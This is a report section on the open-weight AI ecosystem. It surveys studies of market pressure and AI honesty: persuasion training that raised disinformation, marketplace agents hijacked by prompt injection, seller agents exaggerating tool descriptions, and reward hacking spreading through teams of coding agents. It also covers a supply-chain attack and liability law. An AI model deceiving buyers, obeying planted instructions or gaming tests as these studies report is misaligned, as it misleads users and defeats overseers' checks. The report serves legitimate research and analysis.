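The balance between the laboratories and everyone else depends partly on how good the downloadable models are. The best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones. In late 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues judged that closed models performed best and were the most reliable, but that open-weight models were catching up in reasoning and programming.

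A lag of a few months gives a company little time to recover the cost of training a model and limits how much it can charge for abilities that are no longer new. The short lag also leaves little time to prepare for a dangerous ability before anyone can download a model that has it.

The real gap is probably longer than benchmark scores suggest. Laboratories use their newest models internally before selling them, and outsiders can compare only the models they can buy. Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of a model whose developer trained it to do well on similar questions. Developers of closed models can do this too, so it is hard to know how much it affects the gap.

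Although the lag is short and open weights let millions of people own and change a copy of a capable model, only a small number of companies can build new ones. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, is a well-funded company with its own research staff, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, is one of China's largest technology companies.

### Which parts would be hard to replace

The hosting, fine-tuning and tool layers are meaningfully decentralised, because no single host, modifier or tool owner has much power over the rest. If a host shut down, its customers could move to another within hours, though it would be wise to test the new one first. If the developer of a popular fine-tuned model disappeared, somebody with similar data could make another from the same base model. Most tool servers could be replaced too.

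Hugging Face would be harder to replace. People would keep the models they had downloaded and could share them elsewhere, but the documentation, search tools and records of which models derive from which would take time to rebuild. The Model Context Protocol would also be hard to replace. Companies could keep using it if its maintainers stopped work, but thousands of developers would have to change their software to move to a different standard. That makes the hub, the registry and the protocol possible places to intervene, even though most of what passes through them comes from people who don't run them.

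The makers of strong base models are the hardest to replace. If every company that releases open-weight models near the frontier stopped tomorrow, all the existing models would still work, and people would keep fine-tuning them. But if closed models kept improving at the present rate and outsiders couldn't make up the difference with better harnesses or fine-tuning, a three-month lag, for example, would grow to fifteen months after a year. The millions of models on Hugging Face would do little to prevent this, because most are small or derive from someone else's work.

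The evidence therefore suggests that the ecosystem is only partly decentralised. Many independent suppliers offer adaptation, hosting and tools, but few offer strong base models, and the market for those models has lately become less concentrated only slowly. A handful of companies could delay better models by agreeing to wait, but they could not take back the open-weight models people already have.

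## Does commercial competition make AI systems less honest or safe?

The suppliers in this ecosystem compete for customers, and some could sell more if their AI skipped a safety check or exaggerated. In Critch's production web scenario, this pressure leads to people losing control of the economy. Researchers can't run an experiment on that scale, but they have built small markets and teams of AI agents to see how the agents behave.

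The results suggest three separate problems. Developers may train a model on whatever sells, customers' agents may choose badly when they have many offers, and agents may copy one another's bad behaviour. Copying doesn't require competition, so it could also happen inside a single laboratory.

### Training a model on what sells

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. They instructed the models to stay truthful while writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social-media posts about real news articles. A model wrote two messages about each item, and GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on both and chose one.

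El and Zou compared two training methods, neither of which rewarded the model for telling the truth. In rejection fine-tuning, they threw away the message that lost the vote and trained the model to imitate the winning message and the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback did the same but also trained the model to predict the 20 people's comments. If several of them liked a watch case because it sounded soft, the model could learn which part of the pitch had worked.

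After training, each model wrote about 1,024 new items for each task, and GPT-4o checked them for harmful content. The table shows how often it found any before training and after training with text feedback.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
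| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social-media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates went up, but most of the changes were small in absolute terms. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose 40% from its starting rate, or about four more pitches in 1,024. Its social-media disinformation nearly tripled, while Llama's fell by more than a quarter. Even after training, Qwen produced less disinformation than Llama.

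The paper's abstract gives only relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation on social media, and leaves out Llama's decline. Two of its three comparisons combine results from different trained models. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the version of Llama that gained 6.3% had only a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing. For elections, it pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure is from Llama and the second is from a version of Qwen that gained 2.4% in votes. These gains are percentage points above an even split, so a 6.3% gain means the trained model won about 56% of its contests with the untrained one.

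El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by facts such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation and populism still increased, by an average of 18% and 19% in relative terms. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So the harm depends partly on what a particular audience likes.

The commercial incentive seems real. People preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. It is less clear that the incentive to please customers caused the extra false claims. Qwen trained with text feedback won only 50.5% of its sales contests, yet its misrepresentation still rose. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning itself.

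The simulated customers also couldn't find out that they had been misled. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A real customer who received a hard plastic case could return it and leave a bad review.

### Taking the first offer

A seller doesn't need a specially trained model if buyers choose carelessly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers choose among 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want empanadas and outdoor seating at the lowest price. The customer's agent searches, questions the businesses' agents, receives offers and pays.

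The main measure is consumer welfare, the total value that customers receive minus what they pay. Suppose the dishes a customer wants usually cost $20. In the experiment, a fully satisfactory order is then worth $40, so a customer who pays $18 for one gains $22. If the customer wants outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the order is worth nothing and the customer loses $18.

With ideal search, which gave each customer's agent the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. Welfare dropped with realistic search, where the agent had to write its own query and read the results in pages of ten. The leading commercial models still did better than a simple rule that ignored amenities and bought from the cheapest place with the right menu.

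Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. But GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning, and people would probably let it think for longer before it spent their money.

The agents also tended to accept whichever offer arrived first. Depending on the model and the market, they took the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10-to-30-fold advantage for responding quickly, although the advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors (60% to 13.3%). Taking the first offer doesn't hurt the customer when the offers are equally good, but if agents also do this when the offers differ, a restaurant will gain more from using faster software than from improving its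 food.

The researchers wrote dishonest descriptions for some businesses in the market. These included invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, and prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though the strongest prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to fool, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

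Newer models have replaced these, so the particular weaknesses may be gone. The market was also static, with invented businesses and agents that didn't learn from earlier purchases. A customer who had a bad meal couldn't avoid the restaurant next time, which removed one of the main reasons for a restaurant to be honest.

### When sellers rewrite their own descriptions

Sellers' agents may start to exaggerate without anyone asking them to. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set up markets with ten real data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram. In each market, a buyer's agent read short descriptions of the tools and picked one for each of 360 questions, such as how many followers an account had. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which choices would succeed.

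Each tool had a seller's agent that could rewrite the tool's description before every round. The agent saw an example of what its tool returned, all the current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only instruction was to get its tool selected more often. The researchers tried five models as sellers, and with all five, the descriptions came to list more kinds of data, including some that the tools usually didn't return.

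With four of the models, competition made the tool descriptions less accurate but did buyers little harm. The buyers' success rate never ended more than seven points below where it started, and it ended higher in 11 of 16 markets because longer lists of features helped buyers pick out the good tools.

With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied the most popular descriptions until the tools looked nearly alike. One tool was advertised as a source of product data but returned only sellers' contact details. Buyers then mostly chose the first tool listed, and their success on Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, barely above the 28% expected from choosing at random. On Instagram questions, it fell from 77% to 40%.

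Asking sellers in one sentence to claim only what their tools returned made Gemini's exaggeration mild. Telling them in another sentence that revenue depended entirely on being selected made it worse. Buyers in this market saw no ratings or record of past failures. Tang and colleagues think a real marketplace could supply such information by showing what each tool had returned.

Bad behaviour can also spread through direct contact between competitors. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, 2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents running rival vending machines in 20 simulated years. The agents had instructions to make a profit but none about conduct. About 12.6% of the emails contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. False claims were the most common.

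An agent's odds of sending a bad reply were 1.65 times as high when it had received a bad email, and 1.58 times as high when it was short of stock. If an agent would otherwise misbehave in 10% of its replies, the first ratio implies a rate of about 15.5% after a bad email. These are correlations, so they don't prove that one email caused the next. More successful models were neither more nor less likely to misbehave.

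### How one accepted cheat spreads

The clearest evidence of copying comes from agents that weren't competing for customers. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) wrote down designs and predictions for 17 experiments before running them with 20,111 agents (counting an agent once for each round it worked). Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the marking.

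The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. They had instructions not to write code specifically to pass that test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. Most of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

In one experiment, each team of agents shared a file of its members' earlier work, with each piece marked "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" otherwise. Even in the first round, when the file was empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that said code would be accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

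Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. This would make sense if agents both took the file as a sign that cheating is allowed and learned from it how to pass a test that honest code always fails.

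In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and could see six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. Of the planted agents, one always cheated and 64 always submitted honest code. On one problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

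Warnings slowed the spread of cheating. When the planted honest agents told their neighbours about the faulty test, only 12% of agents were cheating after the same three rounds. Timing mattered a lot in smaller teams. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did if the file had already marked it as accepted.

The result for networks is limited. Some networks also worked on a second problem, and no agent cheated on it in 3,055 submissions. Every task was also a programming problem with a faulty test, so an agent could never see an honest colleague succeed. Ordinary teams should have more examples of honest success to copy.

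The model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. That may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks, since Vaid cites *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The study also found that small open-weight models could spread cheating to stronger closed ones, and that a system could end up sending more of its work to the agents that cheated.

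That last result suggests how copying could combine with competition. If a firm pays for any code that passes an automated test, it will send more work to suppliers whose agents exploit the test. Honest suppliers will look worse, at least until their competitors' code fails in use.

### Do buyers pay for safety?

In most of these experiments, buyers had no chance to learn from a bad purchase. Real customers sometimes do, and might prefer a supplier they trust. Jennifer Zou surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026). Of those who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59% put Claude higher, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. But only 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT.

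Trust therefore hasn't been enough to win the consumer market. It may still have commercial value, since 34% of Claude's users had a paid plan, compared with 18% of Gemini's. People who use Claude also trust it much more than people who have only heard of it, perhaps because they learned to trust it through experience, or because people who already trusted it were more likely to start using it.

The survey also had people choose between hypothetical subscriptions, and their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers from reading their conversations. That is a lot for a product many people use for free, but nobody had to pay it, and privacy is only one part of safety. In another survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay for an AI agent, but among those willing to pay, people with more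 trust weren't willing to pay more. This fits the idea that trust attracts customers but doesn't let a company charge them more, although the survey measured trust in AI generally and not in a particular company.

Businesses may have stronger reasons to pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad advice about cancellations costs its agency money through lost reputation or penalties. An agency that reduces these mistakes lowers its costs and can take customers from its rivals. Because part of that benefit comes at the rivals' expense, competition pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profit.

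The model supplier has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. Its safety work helps every agency, but it recovers only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates, so it may invest too little. The favourable result for the agencies also assumes that they pay for their own accidents. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and spending more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit may not be enough to protect the public.

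In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace in which AI merchants wrote listings for products from real catalogues. The merchants were instructed to be honest, but under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false. AI buyers made this worse by strongly preferring listings with invented features to honest ones.

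The marketplace couldn't check the listings, but it could lower a merchant's rating when complaints rose above the normal level, and merchants with low ratings sold less. It ignored complaints up to that level because some satisfied customers complain by mistake. Honest merchants kept all their sales with this allowance, but lost 9% of their sales under a strong penalty without it.

The penalty protected customers by sending them elsewhere, but by itself it hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when they received a short request, after each fall in their rating, to reconsider their recent changes. If the request stayed in memory, the share of false additions fell by about 60 percentage points for the two worst models and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. An AI merchant may fail to respond to an incentive that a human shopkeeper would notice immediately.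 A marketplace can set the penalty, but the merchant's owner would normally decide whether the agent receives this kind of request.

### Which markets reward honesty

The most important condition seems to be whether buyers find out about a bad product in time to act. The theorem by Collina and colleagues that competition favours loyal AI also requires users to recognise good advice. The invoice reader meets this condition fairly well, because if it gets a total wrong, a builder will probably complain within weeks and the customer can switch to another tool. But someone who sees a false death toll in a social-media post may never learn the truth, and whoever posted it has already gained the attention they wanted.

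The seller also has to lose something when buyers find out, through poor ratings, lost repeat business or legal penalties. But as with safety certificates, well-informed buyers offer little protection when the harm falls on other people.

Sellers seem more likely to lie when their products are similar. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, merchants rarely invented features when their products were distinctive, but did so much more often when rivals offered nearly the same thing. This is a problem for a market with thousands of small tool servers, many of which do the same job. More sellers could make prices fairer but descriptions less honest.

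The choice of model can matter as much as the design of the market. The sellers in Tang's study all had the same instruction and the same reasons to exaggerate, but one model ruined the market and four did not. The few laboratories that supply most of the models can therefore make honest selling the default for thousands of firms. A firm that wants its model to exaggerate can still change the instructions or, as El and Zou did, train an open-weight model on whatever persuades its customers.

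## Who is responsible when a harm has many contributors?

If a firm trains its own model to exaggerate and a customer loses money as a result, the firm is fairly clearly to blame. Responsibility is harder to assign when an app that summarises visits to the doctor leaves out a patient's allergy. The cause might be the base model, poor data from one of the hospitals, a mistake in fine-tuning, or a doctor who signed the summary without reading it, so each contributor can plausibly blame the others.

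### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. Blaming whoever is in charge ignores how little that person may have known, and blaming the whole department treats an official who objected the same as one who hid the evidence. Thompson preferred to judge people individually, by what they contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely. He did not excuse ignorance in people who should have known better.

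Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s. The code was faulty, but the machine also lacked hardware safeguards, and its manufacturer was slow to take accident reports seriously. Nissenbaum worried that people have little reason to prevent such failures when nobody has to answer for them.

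In *The Problem of Many Hands* (2012), van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues define the problem as a situation in which it is reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome, but not any of its members. Their example is climate change, where one person's emissions make no noticeable difference. The overfished bay is similar. A supply chain can have the opposite problem, where any one of several parties could have prevented the harm alone, but each can say that somebody else should have acted.

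The question is hard partly because "responsible" can mean at least four things. Suppose a delivery driver reverses over a bicycle that a child left behind the van. The driver caused the damage. The child knew the van came every evening and could have foreseen it. The driver's employer could have prevented it by fitting a reversing camera, and the employer's insurer has to pay.

### How a poisoned package spread

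LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program call more than a hundred language models through one interface. The start-up BerriAI maintains it, and developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the public site for sharing Python software. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two versions that stole passwords and access keys from the computers they ran on.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that checks software for weaknesses. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), hackers had already tampered with Trivy, and LiteLLM's release system installed the tampered version automatically. The attacker apparently used that version to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, then uploaded the malicious versions directly to PyPI.

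FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains how the company became the first to report the attack. One of its engineers was using a code editor with an MCP plugin that installed LiteLLM as a dependency. A bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until the computer crashed, and the engineer investigated. Without that bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

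People downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before the site blocked them, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). LiteLLM says the period was about 40 minutes, but PyPI has its own site's records. There were about 780 downloads a minute, compared with the usual 1,700 or so, and PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations fetch whatever version is newest. The others "pin" the package, meaning they keep a specified version until somebody decides to change it.

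The security firm CloudSEK estimated that the attack exposed 2,500 organisations, though this figure is a reconstruction, not a count of confirmed thefts. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that one confirmed victim was Mercor, which pays doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI laboratories. A lawsuit against Mercor would cover more than 40,000 people whose personal information, including Social Security numbers, the thieves may have taken.

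### Seven parties and four questions

The table applies the four questions to each party in the chain except the attacker, who is plainly guilty but unlikely to compensate anyone.

| Party | Caused it? | Could have foreseen it? | Could have prevented it? | Must pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model developers who bought data from Mercor | No | Only in general | Perhaps, as customers | Unlikely |
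| Downstream modifier of a model | No | Only in general | No | No |
| Host (PyPI) | Passed the package on | Yes, in general | Could have shortened it | Unlikely |
| Author of a harness component (BerriAI) | Yes, unknowingly | Yes, in general | Yes | Possibly |
| Tool-server author (the MCP plugin) | Passed the package on | Only in general | Yes, for the plugin's users | Unlikely |
| Deployer (Mercor) | Held the data and ran the package | Yes, in general | Probably | Most likely |
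| Users (Mercor's contractors) | No | No | No | No, but they bear the loss |

The laboratories' models did not contribute to the theft, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could have refused to work with Mercor until it passed a thorough security audit. According to the compliance website ComplianceHub.Wiki, Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely after the breach. Meta could have used that leverage earlier. The modifier played no part in this case because fine-tuning did not contribute to the theft. If the harm had been dangerous advice from a fine-tuned model, the modifier might have been the main cause, and PyPI would have played no part.

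PyPI could have reduced the damage by acting faster. It blocked the package 72 minutes after the first report. But for telnyx, another package in the same campaign, reports from trusted people triggered an automatic block, which took 117 minutes. Developers create 700 to 800 new projects on the site every day, so its staff can't inspect everything before release.

BerriAI could have pinned Trivy or used short-lived publishing credentials, which are of little use to a thief and which it has since adopted. The plugin's author and Mercor could each have pinned LiteLLM. Mercor could instead have set its software to ignore any version less than three days old. PyPI recommends this kind of delay, with an exception for urgent security fixes. But the delay works only if somebody examines new versions during those three days, and FutureSearch found the malware because its software had installed the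 package immediately.

How much a party could have foreseen can change within months. In October, an attacker published another malicious version of LiteLLM. People downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to figures from the security firm Wiz in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), LiteLLM's own account, reports that the company had accidentally published a master key to one of its internal tools in May. The company noticed, removed the file containing the key and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. The attacker used that key to gain control of all the company's code.

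LiteLLM had also just relaxed a rule requiring every release to be approved from an account tied to a physical device in its office. Wang points out that the attacker could probably have switched off the rule anyway. Still, LiteLLM had a much weaker excuse in October than in March. In March it could say that another company's product had let the attacker in, but in October it knew which key was exposed and what to do about it.

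The lawsuits mostly target the deployer. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) counts at least seven class actions against Mercor. Of the four that ComplianceHub.Wiki describes, three name only Mercor. One of those three alleges that Mercor lacked basic protections such as encryption and a second login check. The fourth also names BerriAI and Delve. Delve certified LiteLLM's security, and the plaintiffs allege that it fabricated hundreds of such certificates. None of the four names Aqua Security or PyPI. No court has ruled on these claims.

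Even a successful lawsuit might not cost Mercor, which investors valued at $10 billion, very much. Typical settlements for data breaches between 2018 and 2021 paid $1 to $5 per person. At that rate, a settlement for 40,000 people would total $40,000 to $200,000, which would give a company little reason to spend more on security. The settlement could be larger because the data are unusually sensitive.

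### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act gives most duties to providers, who develop an AI system or model and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate with the new provider and supply information. Article 25 also requires companies that supply components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on what information and help they will give, but it exempts free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models. LiteLLM's free version would presumably be exempt.

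Developers of general-purpose models, including base models, have separate duties, such as documenting the model for downstream firms. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that somebody who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A common approximation for that computing is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

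Suppose the original developer trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and the bookkeeping firm fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens of invoices. The original training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations and the fine-tuning takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The firm would have to do 100,000 times as much fine-tuning to reach the threshold. A modifier that reaches it has duties only for its own changes, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the official guidelines.

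This test spares thousands of small firms a lot of paperwork, but it measures how much computing a change took, not how dangerous the change is. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take very little computing. On a plain reading, five successive modifiers could each use a fifth of the computing that went into the original model, doubling the total, without any of them becoming a provider.

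The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act, which came into force on 27 July, postpone many of the duties for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include selecting job applicants, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. Duties for other high-risk systems are postponed until 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A recruitment company in Europe therefore has another year before it must follow the Act's cybersecurity rules for such systems. Even then, the Act relies on fines and gives victims no right to compensation.

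The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software and AI. Someone harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The manufacturer is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component that the manufacturer built in. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date.

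If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if this seems likely but is too technically complex for the victim to prove.

Even so, the Directive would do little for people like Mercor's contractors. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the property or data is for professional use. Copying somebody's passport causes none of these harms. European victims of data theft would have a better claim under data-protection law, which lets people seek compensation from a company that broke the rules on handling their data.

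The Directive also requires a defect. If ten thousand products each worked as intended but together did harm, as the boats do in the bay, the victims would have no claim under it. The Commission proposed a separate, fault-based directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

### California's rule on autonomous AI

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. For example, if an agent installs a malicious package without being told to and the package steals customers' data, the firm that ran the agent can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own.

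But the firm can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the theft, that its conduct didn't cause it, or that another company was partly at fault. The law doesn't create a new right to compensation or divide the cost between developer, modifier and user. Its wording may also leave out a host such as PyPI, which distributes software without developing, modifying or using the AI.

### Tracing a model's ancestors

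Rules for developers who modify models are of little use if nobody can tell who modified which model. Model cards often omit a model's origin, and a developer who broke a licence has a reason to leave it out. Researchers have therefore developed tests that check the model itself for traces of its origin.

Tests can already tell fairly reliably whether two models are related. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an earlier test on 160 related pairs and 2,400 unrelated ones. The test, which needs only the models' outputs, identified 146 of the related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. But knowing that two models are related doesn't show which came first.

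Their own method finds the parent by comparing the two models with a third from the same family. A model's parameters define a point in a space with billions of dimensions. If two developers fine-tune a base model for different purposes, producing models A and B, their changes usually have little in common, so the lines from the base model to A and B form roughly a right angle. From A, however, the base model and B lie in similar directions. If the changes are equally large and exactly perpendicular, the cosine of the angle is 0 at the base model and about 0.71 at A. Of the two models being compared, the method identifies the one with the lower cosine as the parent.

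The test picked correctly 95.3% of the time in a collection of 176 language models from 16 families. An investigator who used it to trace five generations, one step at a time, would get all five right about 79% of the time if the errors were independent. The test can fail when two developers make similar changes to the same base model. If the changes are equally large, the test works only when the lines from the base model to the two modified models are more than 60 degrees apart. Laufer's study of Hugging Face found that people often make similar modifications, judging by how they describe their models.

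The method needs the models' parameters, so an outsider can't use it on a model that a company sells only through an API. Li and colleagues also took the correct answers from developers' public declarations, some of which may be wrong. A family tree can show that a dangerous model descends from Llama, for example, but not whether Meta or a later modifier introduced the dangerous behaviour. An investigator would have to test each ancestor for that behaviour, which is possible only if somebody kept a copy.

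### Four proposals for who should pay

Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argued that the party that could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Suppose BerriAI could have prevented the March attack by spending $20,000 on a safer release system, while 2,500 organisations could each have avoided it by spending $500 on pinning their software, or $1.25 million in total. BerriAI should then bear the cost. But pinning protects an organisation against malicious versions of every package it uses. If it uses 100 packages, only $5 of the $500 is for LiteLLM, so the organisations' total falls to $12,500 and they should bear the cost instead. The principle is sensible, but companies may not be able to predict how a court will apply it, which weakens their incentive to take precautions.

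Joint liability lets victims collect their full damages from any one party at fault. Suppose the victims lose $10 million, and a court finds the deployer 50% at fault, a package's maintainer 40% and a tool server's author 10%. The maintainer has $500,000 and the author has nothing. If each party owes only its own share, the victims get $5.5 million. Under joint liability, they can collect all $10 million from the deployer. The deployer can then recover only $500,000 from the maintainer, so it pays $9.5 million despite being 50% at fault.

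That is hard on the deployer, but the alternative is to leave the loss with people who did nothing wrong. It also gives rich companies a reason to check their suppliers. But they may then buy only from suppliers rich enough to pay their share, which would shift business from small contributors to the largest firms.

Strict liability for deployers would make the company that used the AI pay for the harm whether or not it was careless. This is simple for victims. For example, Mercor's contractors knew Mercor, but most had probably never heard of LiteLLM. A deployer can also choose its suppliers and decide which data to keep. But the four-person bookkeeping firm can't inspect a frontier model or negotiate special terms with OpenAI. A careless supplier also has little reason to improve unless the deployer can recover money from it.

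Compulsory insurance would help when the liable party has no money. Insurers could charge less to companies that pin their software versions and cancel exposed keys. But many companies depend on the same components. Suppose 2,500 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 25 claims a year and will rarely see more than 40. If the losses all come from one shared package that fails once a century on average, the insurer pays nothing in most years and then $2.5 billion at once. The average annual payout is the same, but the insurer needs far larger reserves. It might refuse to cover such failures, or governments might have to cover the largest losses.

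For a theft like Mercor's, the best arrangement is probably to hold the deployer strictly liable, let it recover money from careless suppliers, and require insurance for firms that couldn't otherwise pay. This wouldn't work well when no particular deployer caused the harm, as in the bay. A tax or a catch limit works better there than a lawsuit, because nobody has to prove whose extra tonne did the damage.

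### Should open-source contributors pay?

Open-source developers have a strong case against bearing liability. Many are volunteers who earn nothing from their software. They can't choose who uses it or pass the cost of insurance on to buyers. A developer who writes a small tool over a weekend could face a claim for millions of dollars because a hospital later built something on it. The sensible response would be to stop publishing, which would hurt everyone who depends on free software. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability for this reason, although a disclaimer may not bind a third party who never accepted the licence, such as a contractor whose data was stolen.

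One argument against exempting open-source software from liability is that "open source" describes a licence, and some companies that use such licences are ordinary businesses. BerriAI gives away LiteLLM but also has paying customers. A large laboratory may release open weights to attract developers to its other products. If giving away code were enough to avoid liability, companies could move their riskiest components into free packages and sell only the services around them.

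The Product Liability Directive makes a reasonable compromise. It exempts software that developers supply outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds a volunteer's code into a product is liable for any defect in that code. Some cases will be awkward, such as a volunteer who accepts donations or sells a few hours of support. But the rule puts the cost on somebody who earns money from the software and can decide whether to use it. It also gives manufacturers a reason to help pay for the security of free packages, which volunteers often can't afford on their own.

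## Where can anyone intervene?

Lawsuits mostly come after somebody has been hurt. Preventing a harm that thousands of contributors might help cause requires an intervention point, a place in the ecosystem where one party's decision changes what many others can do. The table lists the main ones.

| Intervention point | Who holds it | What it can change | How people get round it | Cost to lawful users |
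|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few manufacturers, and the governments that license exports | Who can train and run large models | Smuggling, renting chips abroad, chips designed to fall just below a limit | Shortages and higher prices |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and smaller providers | Who can rent a lot of computing power | Another provider, false names, many small accounts | Identity checks, less privacy |
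| Closed-model APIs | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Who uses the strongest models, and for what | Resold access, open-weight models | Refused requests, sudden loss of service |
| Model hubs | Hugging Face, Civitai | Which models are easy to find | Copies on other sites | Loss of lawful models |
| Protocols and tool registries | Maintainers and foundations | How agents find and identify tools | Old versions, private connections | Extra work for small developers |
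| Payments | Card networks, processors, issuers of digital currency | Which sites and tools can earn money | Other ways to pay | Lost income for lawful sellers |
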